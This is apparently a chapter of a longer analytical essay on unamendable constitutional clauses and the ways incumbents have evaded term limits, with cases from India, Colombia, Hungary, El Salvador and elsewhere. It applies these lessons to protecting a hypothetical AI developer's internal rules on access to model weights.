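Unamendable clauses have become more common. Yaniv Roznai's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) found them in 17% of constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those enacted between 1945 and 1988, and 53% of those enacted between 1989 and 2013. The count doesn't distinguish clauses that courts enforce from those that everybody ignores.

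Drafters can choose badly when they decide what to make unamendable. Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, made collective ownership of the means of production unamendable. In 1989 parliament amended the clause to remove this protection. Most Portuguese had good reason to welcome the change, and nobody asked the constitutional court to review it. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on unamendable clauses in Europe, cite the constitutional scholar Catarina Santos Botelho's view that Portugal's constitutional identity changed for the better.

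### India's basic structure doctrine

India's constitution has no unamendable clause, and in 1951 its Supreme Court held that parliament could amend any part of it. The court reversed that position in 1967, in a dispute over land reform, and ruled that parliament couldn't reduce fundamental rights by amendment. Parliament responded by amending the constitution to state that it had this power.

*Kesavananda Bharati* (1973) tested that amendment. The head of a Hindu monastery had challenged laws that allowed the state of Kerala to take the monastery's land. Thirteen judges heard the case and held, by seven votes to six, that parliament may amend every provision, including fundamental rights, but may not alter the constitution's "basic structure". The judges issued eleven opinions and did not agree on what the basic structure contains. The chief justice's list included the supremacy of the constitution,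 democratic and republican government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism.

Two years later a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to parliament. In August 1975, after she had declared a state of emergency, parliament passed an amendment that removed disputes over a prime minister's election from the courts and declared hers valid. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment. Gandhi still kept her seat, because parliament had also changed the election law retroactively, and most of the judges held that the basic structure doctrine didn't apply to ordinary laws.

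In 1976 parliament tried to abolish the doctrine by adding two clauses to the amendment article. One barred courts from questioning any amendment, and the other declared parliament's power to amend unlimited. The owners of a nationalised textile mill challenged them in *Minerva Mills* (1980), and all five judges held both clauses void. They reasoned that parliament can't use a limited power of amendment to give itself an unlimited one. By four votes to one they also struck down a provision that shielded laws pursuing the constitution's social goals from challenges based on equality and basic freedoms.

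*Minerva Mills* blocks the two-step change without relying on the constitution's text. An amending body that can't remove a principle also can't get around that restriction by first removing the limit that protects the principle. However, the judges had to find that limit themselves because the written constitution doesn't specify where it lies.

### The delegation theory

Roznai argues that such limits exist whether or not a constitution mentions them. He starts from the distinction Emmanuel Sieyès drew during the French Revolution between constituent and constituted power. Constituent power belongs to the people, who can make a constitution without obeying any earlier one. Parliaments, presidents and courts hold constituted powers, which the constitution gives them and which they must exercise within its terms.

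The power to amend doesn't fit well into either category. It can reshape parliament and the courts, and it produces the same kind of law as the original drafters did. On the other hand, it exists only because the constitution created it, and it has to follow a set procedure. Roznai concludes that it is a delegated power, somewhere between the two. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A constitution gets its authority from the people, exercising their constituent power.
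2. Through the amendment clause, the people delegate part of that power to a body such as parliament.
3. A delegate must respect the terms and purpose of the delegation, as a trustee must respect the terms of a trust.
4. The purpose is to amend the constitution, which excludes destroying or replacing it.
5. A constitution that loses its basic principles has become a different constitution.
6. An amendment that removes a basic principle is therefore beyond the delegate's power, even if the text contains no such limit.

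Roznai adds that a delegate must act in good faith, which rules out using an amendment to decide an individual case. Indian MPs used one this way when they declared Gandhi's election valid. Four members at the example developer did something similar when they suspended Rules A and B on Monday and restored them on Wednesday. Both votes were formally rule changes, but together they decided an access question in the chief executive's favour.

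The theory resolves the apparent contradiction by ranking constitutional rules according to who made them. A clause made by the people outranks an amendment made by their delegate, even if the amendment is newer. For the same reason, Roznai thinks an unamendable clause protects itself even if it doesn't mention itself. He regards repealing the clause first and then amending what it protected as a fraud on the constitution.

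It also follows that a delegate can't bind its successors, who have the same rank. In 1861 the United States Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have forbidden any later amendment empowering Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, but even if enough had, on Roznai's view a later amendment could have repealed it. Bangladesh's parliament made large parts of its constitution unamendable in 2011, and the country's High Court declared the clause void in December 2024. If Roznai is right, the example developer's committee can't make Rule A unamendable by its own vote. The board would have to do so when it set out the committee's powers.

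Some amendment procedures face stricter limits than others. Roznai (2015) argues in *The Spectrum of Constitutional Amendment Powers* that a procedure should face fewer limits the more it resembles democratic constitution-making, and more limits the more it resembles ordinary legislation. On his view, an elected convention followed by a referendum would face few limits, while a simple parliamentary majority would face all of them.

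### Objections to the premises

Many constitutions don't fit the first premise. Roznai acknowledges that foreign powers imposed some of them, as in Japan after 1945, and soldiers who had seized power oversaw the writing of Turkey's present one. Acar (2017), in *On Yaniv Roznai's Theory of Substantive Unamendability*, points out that a clause deserves less deference if it came from a coup. Roznai accepts that the constituent power is a democratic power, but then somebody must decide whether a founding was democratic, and Acar asks which body could do that.

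Stone (2018), in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, an essay with the same title as Roznai's book, points out that the people who amend a constitution may represent the public better than those who made it. The colonial politicians who wrote Australia's constitution in the 1890s largely excluded women and Aboriginal people, who can now vote in amendment referendums. It is hard to see why the earlier, narrower group should outrank the later one.

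The second and third premises rely on an analogy with agents and trustees. An ordinary agent can ask her principal about unclear instructions, and the principal can change the instructions or dismiss her. Acar objects that "the people" change with every generation, so the limits the founders had in mind may no longer reflect what the principal wants. He adds that nothing can call the constituent power into action, since by definition it operates outside the law. In practice, a court decides what the absent principal would have wanted. The analogy worked much better in the Trethowan case, because the New South Wales parliament had received its powers from a British parliament that was still sitting and could have changed them.

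The fourth premise is the most open to attack. The people can delegate the power to replace the whole constitution if they want to. The constitutions of Spain and Austria both provide procedures for their own total revision. Roznai replies that even an unlimited delegation is for amending the constitution and not for destroying it, but this assumes what he has to prove. Stone accepts that unamendability is conceptually possible but denies that it follows from the nature of a constitution. She suggests that being easy to change might be part of a constitution's identity, in which case a court that invented limits on amendment would itself be altering that identity. She makes an exception for an amendment that leaves nothing worth calling a constitution, for example by abolishing the rule of law.

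Acar also doubts that every constitution has a coherent set of basic principles, as the fifth premise requires. India's drafters compromised between socialists and defenders of private property, so it was never clear whether the right to property was basic. In 1978 parliament removed it from the list of fundamental rights. Turkey's founders chose a secular state and the constitution makes secularism unamendable, but Turks have fought over it for decades. When political groups adopt a constitution as a compromise, a judge who declares one side's principle basic is breaking their agreement.

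Some amendments that change a constitution's identity are improvements. Hungary left communism in 1989 by amending its communist constitution, and Chile became a democracy in the early 1990s by amending an authoritarian one. Roznai thinks that both countries later lost legitimacy as a result, and he would have preferred a clean break, but a peaceful transition seems worth having even if its legal origins are awkward.

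The case for express limits largely survives these objections. People who create an amending body can withhold some powers from it, and the theory explains why that body must then obey those limits. The case for implied limits is much weaker, because it depends on reading a particular purpose into a text that doesn't state it. Stone seems right to take the middle position that a court may have good grounds to find an implied limit in a particular constitution but can't infer one from the word "amend" alone.

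### Colombia, Kenya and Israel

Colombia's constitution lets its Constitutional Court review amendments only for procedural errors. In 2003 the court held that this included checking whether the amending body had the power to make the amendment, and that no amending body had the power to replace the constitution with a different one. Under its "substitution test", the judges identify an essential element of the constitution, examine how the amendment affects it, and decide whether the amendment replaces it with its opposite or with something wholly different.

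The court applied this test in 2005 and let President Álvaro Uribe stand for a second term. His supporters then collected millions of signatures for a referendum on allowing a third. In February 2010 the court voted seven to two to stop the referendum. It found serious procedural faults, including spending above the legal limit in the signature campaign. It also held that twelve years in office would let one president shape the bodies meant to check him, because their members' terms were set on the assumption that presidents would leave sooner. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

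The ruling fits poorly with Roznai's spectrum, on which a proposal that voters had requested and would have voted on should face few limits. The Colombian judges reasoned that people voting in a referendum regulated by the constitution are exercising a power under the constitution. Daly (2019), in *Translating popular sovereignty as unfettered constitutional amendability*, similarly argues that the procedure for amending referendums in general shapes and restricts the people's power in advance. Someone other than the voters has usually chosen the question and the date. In April 2017, Turkish voters narrowly approved a large package of amendments that replaced parliamentary government with a strong presidency. Acar warns that populist governments can use a referendum to give such changes more legitimacy than they deserve.

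Kenya's Supreme Court took the opposite view from Colombia's. President Uhuru Kenyatta and his former rival Raila Odinga had promoted a bill to make dozens of changes to the 2010 constitution. Two lower courts blocked it under the basic structure doctrine. The first, the High Court, held that changing the basic structure required civic education, public participation, a constituent assembly and a referendum. In March 2022 the Supreme Court held by six votes to one that the doctrine did not apply in Kenya. The constitution already required a referendum for changes to a list of fundamental matters, and the majority saw no reason for judges to add another tier of amendment rules.

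The bill still failed because the court held that a president may not use the popular initiative, through which Kenya's constitution allows citizens to propose amendments. The court stopped the incumbent by enforcing the written procedure, without having to decide which principles were basic.

Israel's courts had no such procedure to enforce. The country has a series of Basic Laws instead of a single constitution, and parliament can amend most of them by a simple majority. In July 2023 the governing coalition passed an amendment that barred courts from striking down ministers' decisions as unreasonable. It passed by 64 votes to none while the opposition boycotted the vote. All fifteen judges of the High Court of Justice heard the challenge. On 1 January 2024 twelve of them held that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, and eight held that this amendment was void because it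 severely damaged Israel's core character as a democracy.

On Roznai's spectrum, review is most justified here because the legislature passed the amendment by the same procedure as ordinary legislation. But the court split eight to seven on whether the amendment was extreme enough to strike down. Two of the eight judges in the majority had already retired and had three months to finish pending cases. If the court had ruled a few weeks later, without those two, the amendment would have survived by seven votes to six.

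### Who gets the last word

Defenders of judicial review of ordinary laws often point out that a large enough majority can overrule judges by amending the constitution. Garlicki and Roznai acknowledge that this defence fails once judges can strike down amendments too.

India provides the hardest case. In 2014 its parliament passed, with almost no opposition, an amendment that let a commission including the law minister select senior judges. More than half of the states ratified it. The following year the Supreme Court struck it down by four votes to one, holding that judicial independence is part of the constitution's basic structure. The ruling restored a system in which senior judges choose their colleagues. The majority may have been right about the danger of political appointments, but it was deciding a dispute about the power of judges.

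In 2011 Bangladesh's highest court voted four to three to strike down an amendment that required neutral caretaker governments to run elections. In 2024 an uprising brought down the government, and most of the court's judges resigned. In November 2025 the court, with a changed membership, reversed the 2011 ruling and revived the caretaker system for future elections.

Roznai answers that a court which voids an amendment leaves the last word with the people, who can always make a new constitution. This reply is stronger where they have a practical way to do so. Colombia's constitution lets Congress ask voters to call a constituent assembly, so Uribe's supporters had another route, but India's constitution has no similar procedure. The legal scholar Joel Colón-Ríos has asked whether courts in countries without one should reject the doctrine entirely, because otherwise only a revolution could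 change the principles it protects.

A narrow test reduces the problem but does not remove it. Duncan (2018), a book review in the *New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law*, describes Roznai's test for cases where the limit is only implied. Judges would identify the fundamental principle at stake and strike down the amendment only if it destroyed that principle or made the constitution unrecognisable. They would uphold an amendment that only made an exception, such as a ban on burning the flag in a country that protects free expression. The court would rarely intervene under this test, but a seven-judge court could still split four to three over what counts as an exception.

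### What effective review depends on

Whoever reviews amendments has to be outside the control of the people who pass them. The day after *Kesavananda*, the Indian government appointed a new chief justice from the minority, passing over three judges with more seniority who had ruled against it. In 2008, Turkey's Constitutional Court voided an amendment that would have allowed headscarves in universities. Acar describes that ruling as one reason for the 2010 amendments that changed the court's composition, and the court later became far more reluctant to intervene. In 2019, Slovakia's court became the first in Europe to strike down an amendment on the basis of an implied limit, and parliament removed the court's power to review amendments the next year. Mexico's incumbents also removed judicial review of amendments, and judges in Honduras used the doctrine against a presidential term limit.

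In a more recent example, Pakistan's parliament passed an amendment in November 2025 that created a new court for constitutional cases. At the time, the Supreme Court was hearing challenges to an earlier amendment. The president appointed the new court's first judges on the prime minister's advice.

Someone must also have the right to bring a case. In Colombia, any citizen can challenge an amendment, and the court automatically reviews laws that call a constitutional referendum. In Turkey, only the president or a fifth of the members of parliament can bring a challenge, which is little use if they all support the change. Nobody challenged Portugal's 1989 amendment, so no court ruled on whether it was valid.

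Courts can usually find out what an amendment contains because parliaments publish amendments, but they may need evidence of how it came about. In 2010, the Colombian judges could consider the campaign's overspending because the electoral authorities had its accounts. An AI company can keep secret both a change to its access rules and the purpose of that change.

Finally, officials have to obey the ruling. Duncan observes that judges depend on the other branches of government to enforce their judgments, including the branch that has just lost the case. Uribe might have held his referendum anyway if the electoral authorities, the army and his own party had cooperated.

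These conditions tend to fail together. Garlicki and Roznai report Acar's finding, in a later article, that courts have been more willing to void amendments where democracy is working badly. Governments in those places are also more likely to replace the judges or ignore them. Gradual change also causes trouble, as in Austria's "creeping total revision". A government with enough support can avoid amendment altogether by adopting a new constitution, as Hungary's did in 2011.

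### Which of the developer's rules could be unamendable

Rule D, on customer tiers, clearly should stay amendable, because nobody can say today which tiers the company will need next year. Rule B, which requires two approvers for access to weights, has a stronger case for being unamendable because a mistake could be irreversible, but requiring six votes to amend it would suit it better. The weights it protects this year may be less capable in five years than models anyone can download. If Rule B were unamendable, each copy would still need two signatures, and staff would learn to treat the rule as a formality. Contiades and Fotiadou (2019) discuss a similar worry that constitutions too rigid to adapt often fail.

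Rule A is the best candidate for a permanent rule. It forbids people to grant access to themselves, and they would rarely have an honest reason to want an exception, since a colleague can approve any request that deserves approval. The company can keep a second approver on call for overnight emergencies. It would lose almost nothing by making Rule A permanent, though the rule protects little without Rule B.

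Only part of Rule C could be permanent. The company will need to change its auditor and the format of the log from time to time, but it has no obvious reason to change the principle that someone outside the company can read a complete record of who received access. The board would have to include the word "outside" in the unamendable clause. Otherwise a later committee could replace the auditor with a panel of employees and call this a modification, as the German majority did in 1970.

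Roznai's theory fits this company better than it fits most states. The committee gets its powers from the board, which can meet within days and say what it intended, while the intentions of a whole people have to be guessed. If the board's resolution creating the committee withholds any power to repeal or suspend Rule A, Monday's vote to suspend the rule was void from the start, and the board can declare it void.

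But the board is a poor reviewer if the chief executive controls it, and it could also change the resolution. The outside auditor has the facts but no authority to void anything, and the company pays her. A court has authority and independence, but in most companies only directors or shareholders could bring such a case, and they may never hear of the vote. None of them meets all the conditions, so the developer would have to divide the work. Its contract with the auditor could entitle her to see every rule change and refer it to an independent arbitrator, whose ruling the access administrators would have to follow.

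The arbitrator would also have to rule before a change took effect. The Colombian and Kenyan courts both ruled before the proposed amendments took effect, so nothing needed undoing. If the example developer's arbitrator voided Monday's vote on Friday, the chief executive would already have had the unrestricted model for three days. A change that loosens Rule A or Rule C would therefore have to stay out of the permission system until the auditor had seen it and the deadline for referring it had passed.

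## How incumbents have changed rules meant to bind them

An arbitrator who must approve changes to a rule protects it only as long as nobody can replace the arbitrator or abolish the post. Presidents and governing parties have done both to courts that blocked them, usually while following the written procedure. An executive who wanted to escape an AI access policy would have most of the same options.

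### Abusive constitutionalism

The legal scholar David Landau introduced the term "abusive constitutionalism" in 2013. It means using the lawful procedures for amending or replacing a constitution to make a country significantly less democratic. For example, a governing party might extend the president's term or weaken the courts that check him. *Constraining Constitutional Change* (Landau and Dixon, 2015) adds that such changes are often hard to reverse.

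Incumbents have good reason to amend the constitution rather than use force. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley et al., 2020) cites a count of 61 coups and attempted coups in the 1960s, against two in 2017. Even the officers who removed Zimbabwe's president that year denied on television that they were carrying out a military takeover. An amendment is more respectable than a coup, and it also lets the president stay in office legally, so an official who would have refused an unlawful order no longer has a rule to cite.

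Landau's definition depends on how a change affects democracy, which can't be judged from the procedure alone. A two-thirds vote can dismantle a court or rebuild one. Two Hungarian governments have now used such a majority, each claiming to repair the damage its predecessor had done.

### How presidents try to outstay their terms

Term limits are a good test of whether constitutional rules hold because it is clear when a president has to leave, and one who stays has either changed the rule or found a way around it. Versteeg and her colleagues examined countries whose constitutions had contained a presidential term limit at any point since 2000. They found 234 terms due to expire in 106 countries by August 2018 and recorded what each president did as the date approached.

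The study counted 60 attempts to evade presidential term limits, six of them to benefit a past or future president. About a third of presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the attempts. No president simply ignored the constitution in any of the 60.

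| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Peru's Alberto Fujimori used a new constitution to restart the count of his presidential terms. Bolivia's Evo Morales filled the highest court with sympathetic judges, who interpreted the law in a way that removed his term limit. Vladimir Putin continued to govern Russia while Dmitry Medvedev held the presidency.

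The success rates do not show which method works best, because presidents choose the method that suits their position and the rarer strategies have only a handful of cases each. A president who already controls the judges will go to court, while one with a large majority in parliament will propose an amendment. Of the 15 amendments that failed, 12 did so because the president met unexpected resistance. In four of those he gave up quickly, and in the other eight he pressed on, often by harassing his opponents. Two more failed because the president's own party turned against him, and only one, in Colombia in 2010, failed because a court stopped it.

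In 2009, Niger's constitutional court ruled that President Mamadou Tandja could not hold a referendum on staying in office for three more years, because the constitution made the term limit unamendable. Tandja dismissed the judges, appointed new ones, began to rule by decree and held the referendum that August. Soldiers overthrew him six months later. Courts more often sided with the president, and they played some part in 30% of the successful evasions of term limits.

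Versteeg and colleagues conclude that defenders of term limits might do better to build broad resistance movements than to rely on courts. The evidence supports their doubts about courts, but resistance and formal rules often worked together. In Malawi in July 2002, President Bakili Muluzi's amendment to abolish term limits fell three votes short of the required two thirds, though it would have passed easily under simple majority rule. Students, churches, foreign donors and eight members of Muluzi's own party had campaigned against it, but they needed only a third of parliament to block it. When Muluzi's side later proposed allowing just one extra term, the opposition had grown and the bill never got out of committee.

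In Burkina Faso, the amendment threshold seemed unlikely to stop President Blaise Compaoré from extending his 27 years in power, because he appeared to have enough votes in parliament. In October 2014 protesters burned the parliament building, and the army then forced him to resign.

The study can't count the presidents who decided they couldn't reach the required majority and left on time, though it says there are probably some. The success rate of 25 in 40 therefore describes presidents who thought they could win, and doesn't show that amendment rules fail most of the time.

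A demanding amendment rule does little to stop an incumbent who has enough support or control. Rwanda protected its presidential term limit with its hardest amendment procedure, a three-quarters vote in both chambers followed by a referendum. In 2015, after 3.6 million people signed petitions in favour, both chambers voted overwhelmingly to let President Paul Kagame run again, and more than 98% of voters approved the change in the referendum. China's legislature abolished the country's presidential term limit in 2018 with 2,958 of 2,964 votes.

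### Hungary and the two-thirds majority

In April 2010 an alliance led by Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in Hungary and 263 of the 386 seats in its single-chamber parliament. Two thirds of the members could amend the constitution, so the alliance could do so alone.

The alliance's one remaining obstacle was a 1995 provision requiring four fifths of the members to approve the rules for preparing a new constitution. The provision was meant to stop any one side from writing the constitution alone, but it could itself be deleted by a two-thirds vote. The alliance deleted it in July 2010, an example of the two-step change. On 18 April 2011, five weeks after the draft reached parliament, members adopted the new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44. Two opposition parties boycotted the process.

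The alliance also weakened the Constitutional Court by taking control of nominations, increasing the number of judges from 11 to 15, and removing most laws on taxes and the budget from the court's review. The court still struck down some of the government's laws. Parliament responded on 11 March 2013 with an amendment, passed by 265 votes to 11 with 33 abstentions, that wrote several of the rejected provisions into the Fundamental Law. From then on, the court could review whether an amendment had followed the correct procedure, but not its content.

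The Fundamental Law also required a two-thirds vote of the members present to change laws on many subjects, including elections and the courts. This would have protected much of Fidesz's system from a future government with only an ordinary majority. The protection lasted until another party won two thirds of the seats.

On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution, according to Topky.sk's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?* Sadurski (2026) notes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote. In 2022 Fidesz had won 68% of the seats with the same share of the vote. The electoral system let little more than half the voters satisfy a two-thirds requirement that sounds as if it needs broad agreement.

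Tisza quickly used its majority to amend the constitution. On 15 June parliament barred anyone who had been prime minister for eight years from holding the office again. Antena 3's *Ungaria limitează la opt ani mandatul de premier* explains that the limit counts all service since May 1990, so it excludes Orbán, who governed for 20 years. Fidesz called the amendment retroactive and said Tisza had designed it for one man. Tisza replied that it regulates only future appointments and will also limit Magyar.

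On 13 July parliament passed a further amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the vote, as iDNES.cz's *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta* (2026) reported. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, and limited members of parliament to 12 years in office, which will keep several prominent Fidesz politicians from standing again. It also restored the Constitutional Court's power to review budget laws and reinstated the retirement age of 70 for its judges. The age limit forced out four of the court's 15 judges, including its president, an Orbán ally.

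Magyar warned Sulyok that parliament would begin removing him if he did not sign the amendment within five days. Sulyok signed on 18 July. In a statement carried by Știrile ProTV's *Președintele Ungariei, Tamas Sulyok, a promulgat amendamentul care îi pune capăt mandatului*, he called the amendment a shameful abuse of power but said a president could not ask the Constitutional Court to review an amendment's content. Fidesz, not expecting to need the court's help, had created that restriction in 2013.

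Observers disagree about whether Tisza's amendments are also abusive. Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar* reports that Human Rights Watch compared the July amendment to the measures Fidesz had used to take over public institutions. András Baka, whose term as president of Hungary's supreme court Fidesz cut short in 2011 after he criticised its judicial reforms, defended the amendment on the condition that it leads to a new constitutional order. He conceded that such measures would be unacceptable in a country with a working rule of law, but argued that Orbán's appointees were there to keep Orbán's system alive after an election defeat, not to limit the government.

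His argument is plausible, but any new majority can make the same argument about the officials it inherits. A better sign of Tisza's intentions will be whether it gives up the power it has been using. In July, one of its leading members told a Hungarian news site that the party wanted an electoral system under which no single party was likely to win two thirds of the seats, and that it hoped to adopt this system within two years.

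In December the government published a draft bill on preparing a new constitution. According to Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026), a 40-member body would review the government's text. Tisza, the governing party, would nominate ten members, other parties another ten, and civil society groups, universities and legal institutions the rest. The government would have to give detailed reasons for ignoring the body's advice, and voters would decide on the final text in a referendum. This process is far more open than the one in 2011. However, the body could only advise, and Tisza could still pass the constitution in parliament without votes from other parties. Of the planned steps, only the referendum would allow people outside the party to stop it.

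### El Salvador and the missing election

El Salvador's constitution used to require two successive legislatures to approve any amendment, the first by a simple majority and the second by two thirds. Voters elected the second legislature after the first vote, so they could punish a party that had proposed an amendment they disliked.

President Nayib Bukele's party, New Ideas, removed this requirement while complying with it. On 29 April 2024, two days before its term ended, the outgoing legislature approved a change to Article 248, the amendment clause. Voters had already chosen the next legislature in February, so they had no chance to respond. On 29 January 2025, the new legislature ratified the change by 57 votes to 3. A single legislature could now both approve and ratify an amendment, if three quarters of its members voted for ratification.

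The change raised the share of votes needed from two thirds to three quarters, but New Ideas could still meet it. The party held 54 of the 60 seats and could count on 57 with its allies. Under the old procedure, it would have had to wait for the 2027 election.

El Salvador's legislature used the new procedure on 31 July 2025. El Diario de Hoy's *Nuevas Ideas usó constancias del Diario Oficial para ratificar reformas constitucionales* (2025) reports that the legislature approved and ratified an amendment allowing a president to seek re-election indefinitely between 4:34 and 9:57 p.m. that day. The constitution required publication in the official gazette between the two votes, and a member held up certificates showing that the amendment had been published that evening. The vote was again 57 to 3. The legislature also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and abolished the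 second round of presidential elections. International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, notes that the legislature also shortened Bukele's current term so that the new rules would apply in 2027.

Amnesty International's *El Salvador constitutional reform without consultation put human rights at risk* (2025) criticises the January change for sharply reducing the time for public engagement. Opponents of a longer presidency had an evening to organise in El Salvador, compared with months in Malawi between the first proposal and the second.

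Article 248 of the constitution should have been a stronger safeguard, because it prohibited any amendment to the rule on alternation in the presidency. But by 2025 no independent court was left to enforce it. On 1 May 2021 the legislature had dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and chosen replacements the same night. Four months later the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although lawyers had long read the constitution as forbidding it.

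### Ecuador and the small amendment

A constitution with several amendment procedures needs someone to decide which one applies. Ecuador's 2008 constitution distinguishes amendments from partial reforms. The National Assembly can pass an amendment by a two-thirds vote after two debates a year apart, but a partial reform also needs a referendum. An amendment cannot alter the fundamental structure of the constitution, restrict rights or change the amendment procedure itself.

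In 2014 the party of Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, proposed 17 constitutional changes, one of which would remove the limit on re-election. Correa was already in his last permitted term. The Constitutional Court, which had to choose the procedure, ruled on 31 October that the Assembly could pass 16 of the changes, including the one on re-election, without a referendum. The judges reasoned that unlimited re-election restricts nobody's rights, because voters gain another candidate and can still reject him.

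This argument is limited to one election at a time and leaves out the effect of a long presidency on other institutions, an effect that had worried Colombia's judges in 2010. If a president's long stay in office changes how independent the courts and the electoral authorities are, it changes the structure of the state even though no voter loses a right.

The Assembly passed the amendments on 3 December 2015 by 100 votes to 8, with one abstention. After large protests, Correa's party had added a provision that delayed unlimited re-election until after the 2017 election, so he did not run that year. His successor then called a referendum, and in February 2018 about 64% of voters chose to restore the limit.

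The referendum result suggests that the court's classification decided the outcome, since the public might well have rejected the same proposal in a 2015 vote. The result isn't proof, because Correa had left office by 2018 and the new president was campaigning against him. But a governing party that expected to win a referendum would have had little reason to avoid one.

### Honduras and the court that removed a permanent rule

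Honduras's 1982 constitution protected its presidential term limit more heavily than most. It allowed a president a single term and made the ban on re-election unamendable. A public official who even proposed changing the ban would lose office immediately and could not hold another for ten years. In 2009 soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya from the country after he tried to hold a poll on calling a constituent assembly, which his opponents described as a plan to stay in power.

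Honduras's Supreme Court set aside the constitutional ban on presidential re-election without any amendment. In December 2012 Congress, under its president, Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges of the court's constitutional chamber and appointed replacements. Hernández became the country's president in 2014. Members of his party and a former president then asked the chamber to set the ban aside, and on 22 April 2015 it did so unanimously. Hernández won a second term in November 2017, in an election so irregular that the Organization of American States called for a new one.

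The judges held that the ban and its penalties violated the rights to free expression and political participation, which international human rights treaties protect. Part of this is reasonable, because a rule that punishes people for proposing a constitutional change does restrict political speech. But the judges could have struck down the penalties and left the term limit alone.

Their ruling also inverted the unconstitutional amendment doctrine, which protects the original constitution from amendments, by setting aside one of the original provisions. Courts can therefore use their power of interpretation to set aside even a clause that no one may amend.

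*Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) uses its title for decisions in which judges intentionally attack the core of electoral democracy, such as rulings that remove term limits. For an incumbent, a ruling has advantages over an amendment because it needs a few judges instead of a supermajority, and it looks like enforcement of the constitution.

### Mexico and the end of judicial review of amendments

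In June 2024 Mexico's governing coalition won 364 of the 500 seats in the lower house with a little over half the vote. In September it amended the constitution so that voters would elect all the country's judges, including Supreme Court justices. Opponents challenged the amendment, and several cases reached the Supreme Court.

While those cases were pending, the coalition passed another amendment, which barred every court from hearing challenges to constitutional amendments, including the challenges not yet decided. The Senate approved it on 25 October by 85 votes to 41, and the lower house on 30 October by 343 to 129. More than half of the state legislatures ratified it within about a day, and it took effect on 1 November.

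Supporters said the amendment added little. Mexican law already excluded constitutional amendments from the most common type of rights lawsuit, and the Supreme Court had never struck one down because of its content. Supporters also argued that unelected judges should not overrule two thirds of Congress and a majority of the states. This is a serious argument, and France's Constitutional Council also declines to review amendments. The timing is harder to defend, because the coalition abolished review of amendments' content just as the court was about to use it.

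On 5 November the Supreme Court considered a proposal to void parts of the judicial amendment anyway. The proposal needed the votes of eight of the eleven judges, but only seven supported it, so whether the government would have obeyed such a ruling was never tested. In June 2025 voters elected a new court.

### Where the rule held

Nigeria's constitution limits a president to two terms, and President Olusegun Obasanjo's second was due to end in 2007. His supporters included a provision allowing a third term in a long package of amendments, which needed approval from two thirds of each chamber of the National Assembly and then from two thirds of the 36 state assemblies. On 16 May 2006 the Senate rejected the package by voice vote, so there is no count of the votes. Obasanjo left office the following year.

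Obasanjo's party held 76 of the 109 seats in Nigeria's Senate, about the same proportion as Fidesz held in Hungary in 2010. But many of his own senators voted against him, whereas members of Hungary's governing alliance voted together. Versteeg and colleagues explain such revolts by noting that a party often has to share power among factions, regions or ethnic groups, and that it risks losing ambitious politicians if the top job never becomes free. Nigeria's ruling party had an understanding that the presidency would alternate between north and south. Obasanjo is a southerner, so a third term would have denied northern politicians their turn. It would also have blocked his vice president and several governors who wanted the job.

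The senators also debated on live television, so each had to explain his position to voters. The president's supporters were widely reported to be offering bribes, and a senator who had taken one in private would have had to defend the third term on air.

In Zambia, the government of President Edgar Lungu proposed a large set of constitutional changes, known as Bill 10, which would have weakened parliament's control over public borrowing, among other things. On 29 October 2020 the bill won 105 votes in parliament, six short of the 111 it needed, because the main opposition party refused to support it. Lungu lost the election the next year and handed over power.

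In 2001 supporters of an earlier Zambian president, Frederick Chiluba, drafted an amendment to let him run for a third term, after a campaign of intimidation against his opponents. The day before the bill was due in parliament, he realised it might fail because much of his own party had turned against him, and he dropped it.

Lungu, Obasanjo and Chiluba each needed the consent of people whose careers did not depend on him. Lungu faced an opposition party large enough to block the bill. Obasanjo and Chiluba each faced rivals within his own party who were better off if he left. Fidesz and New Ideas faced neither obstacle, although they had to meet formal thresholds at least as high as Zambia's.

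Publicity and time also helped but were not enough by themselves. Hungary's opposition knew what Fidesz was doing in 2011 but could not stop it, and Ecuador's Assembly waited the required year between debates and then passed its amendments. A few cases with known outcomes can't show how often each condition is sufficient.

### Five routes around a binding rule

Incumbents often combine several methods. Fidesz started with enough votes, then removed the four-fifths requirement, changed the court's membership and finally stopped the court from reviewing the content of amendments. New Ideas replaced the judges four years before it needed them not to intervene. An incumbent blocked from one route may therefore just take another. The table lists the five routes and an equivalent failure for each at the example developer, assuming it has adopted the six-vote requirement for Rule B and the arbitrator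 for Rule A.

| Route | Clearest case | Equivalent at the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Control the votes | Hungary, 2010–2013 | The chief executive fills six of the seven committee seats with people who depend on him, and they repeal Rule B in a valid vote. |
| Lower the threshold | El Salvador, 2025 | Four members first vote to remove the six-vote requirement and then repeal Rule B themselves. |
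| Reclassify the change | Ecuador, 2014–2015 | The product team calls unrestricted access for executives a new customer tier, so the change falls under Rule D and never reaches the committee. |
| Capture the reviewer | Honduras, 2015 | The company appoints a friend of the chief executive as arbitrator, and he rules that Rule A does not apply to chief executives. |
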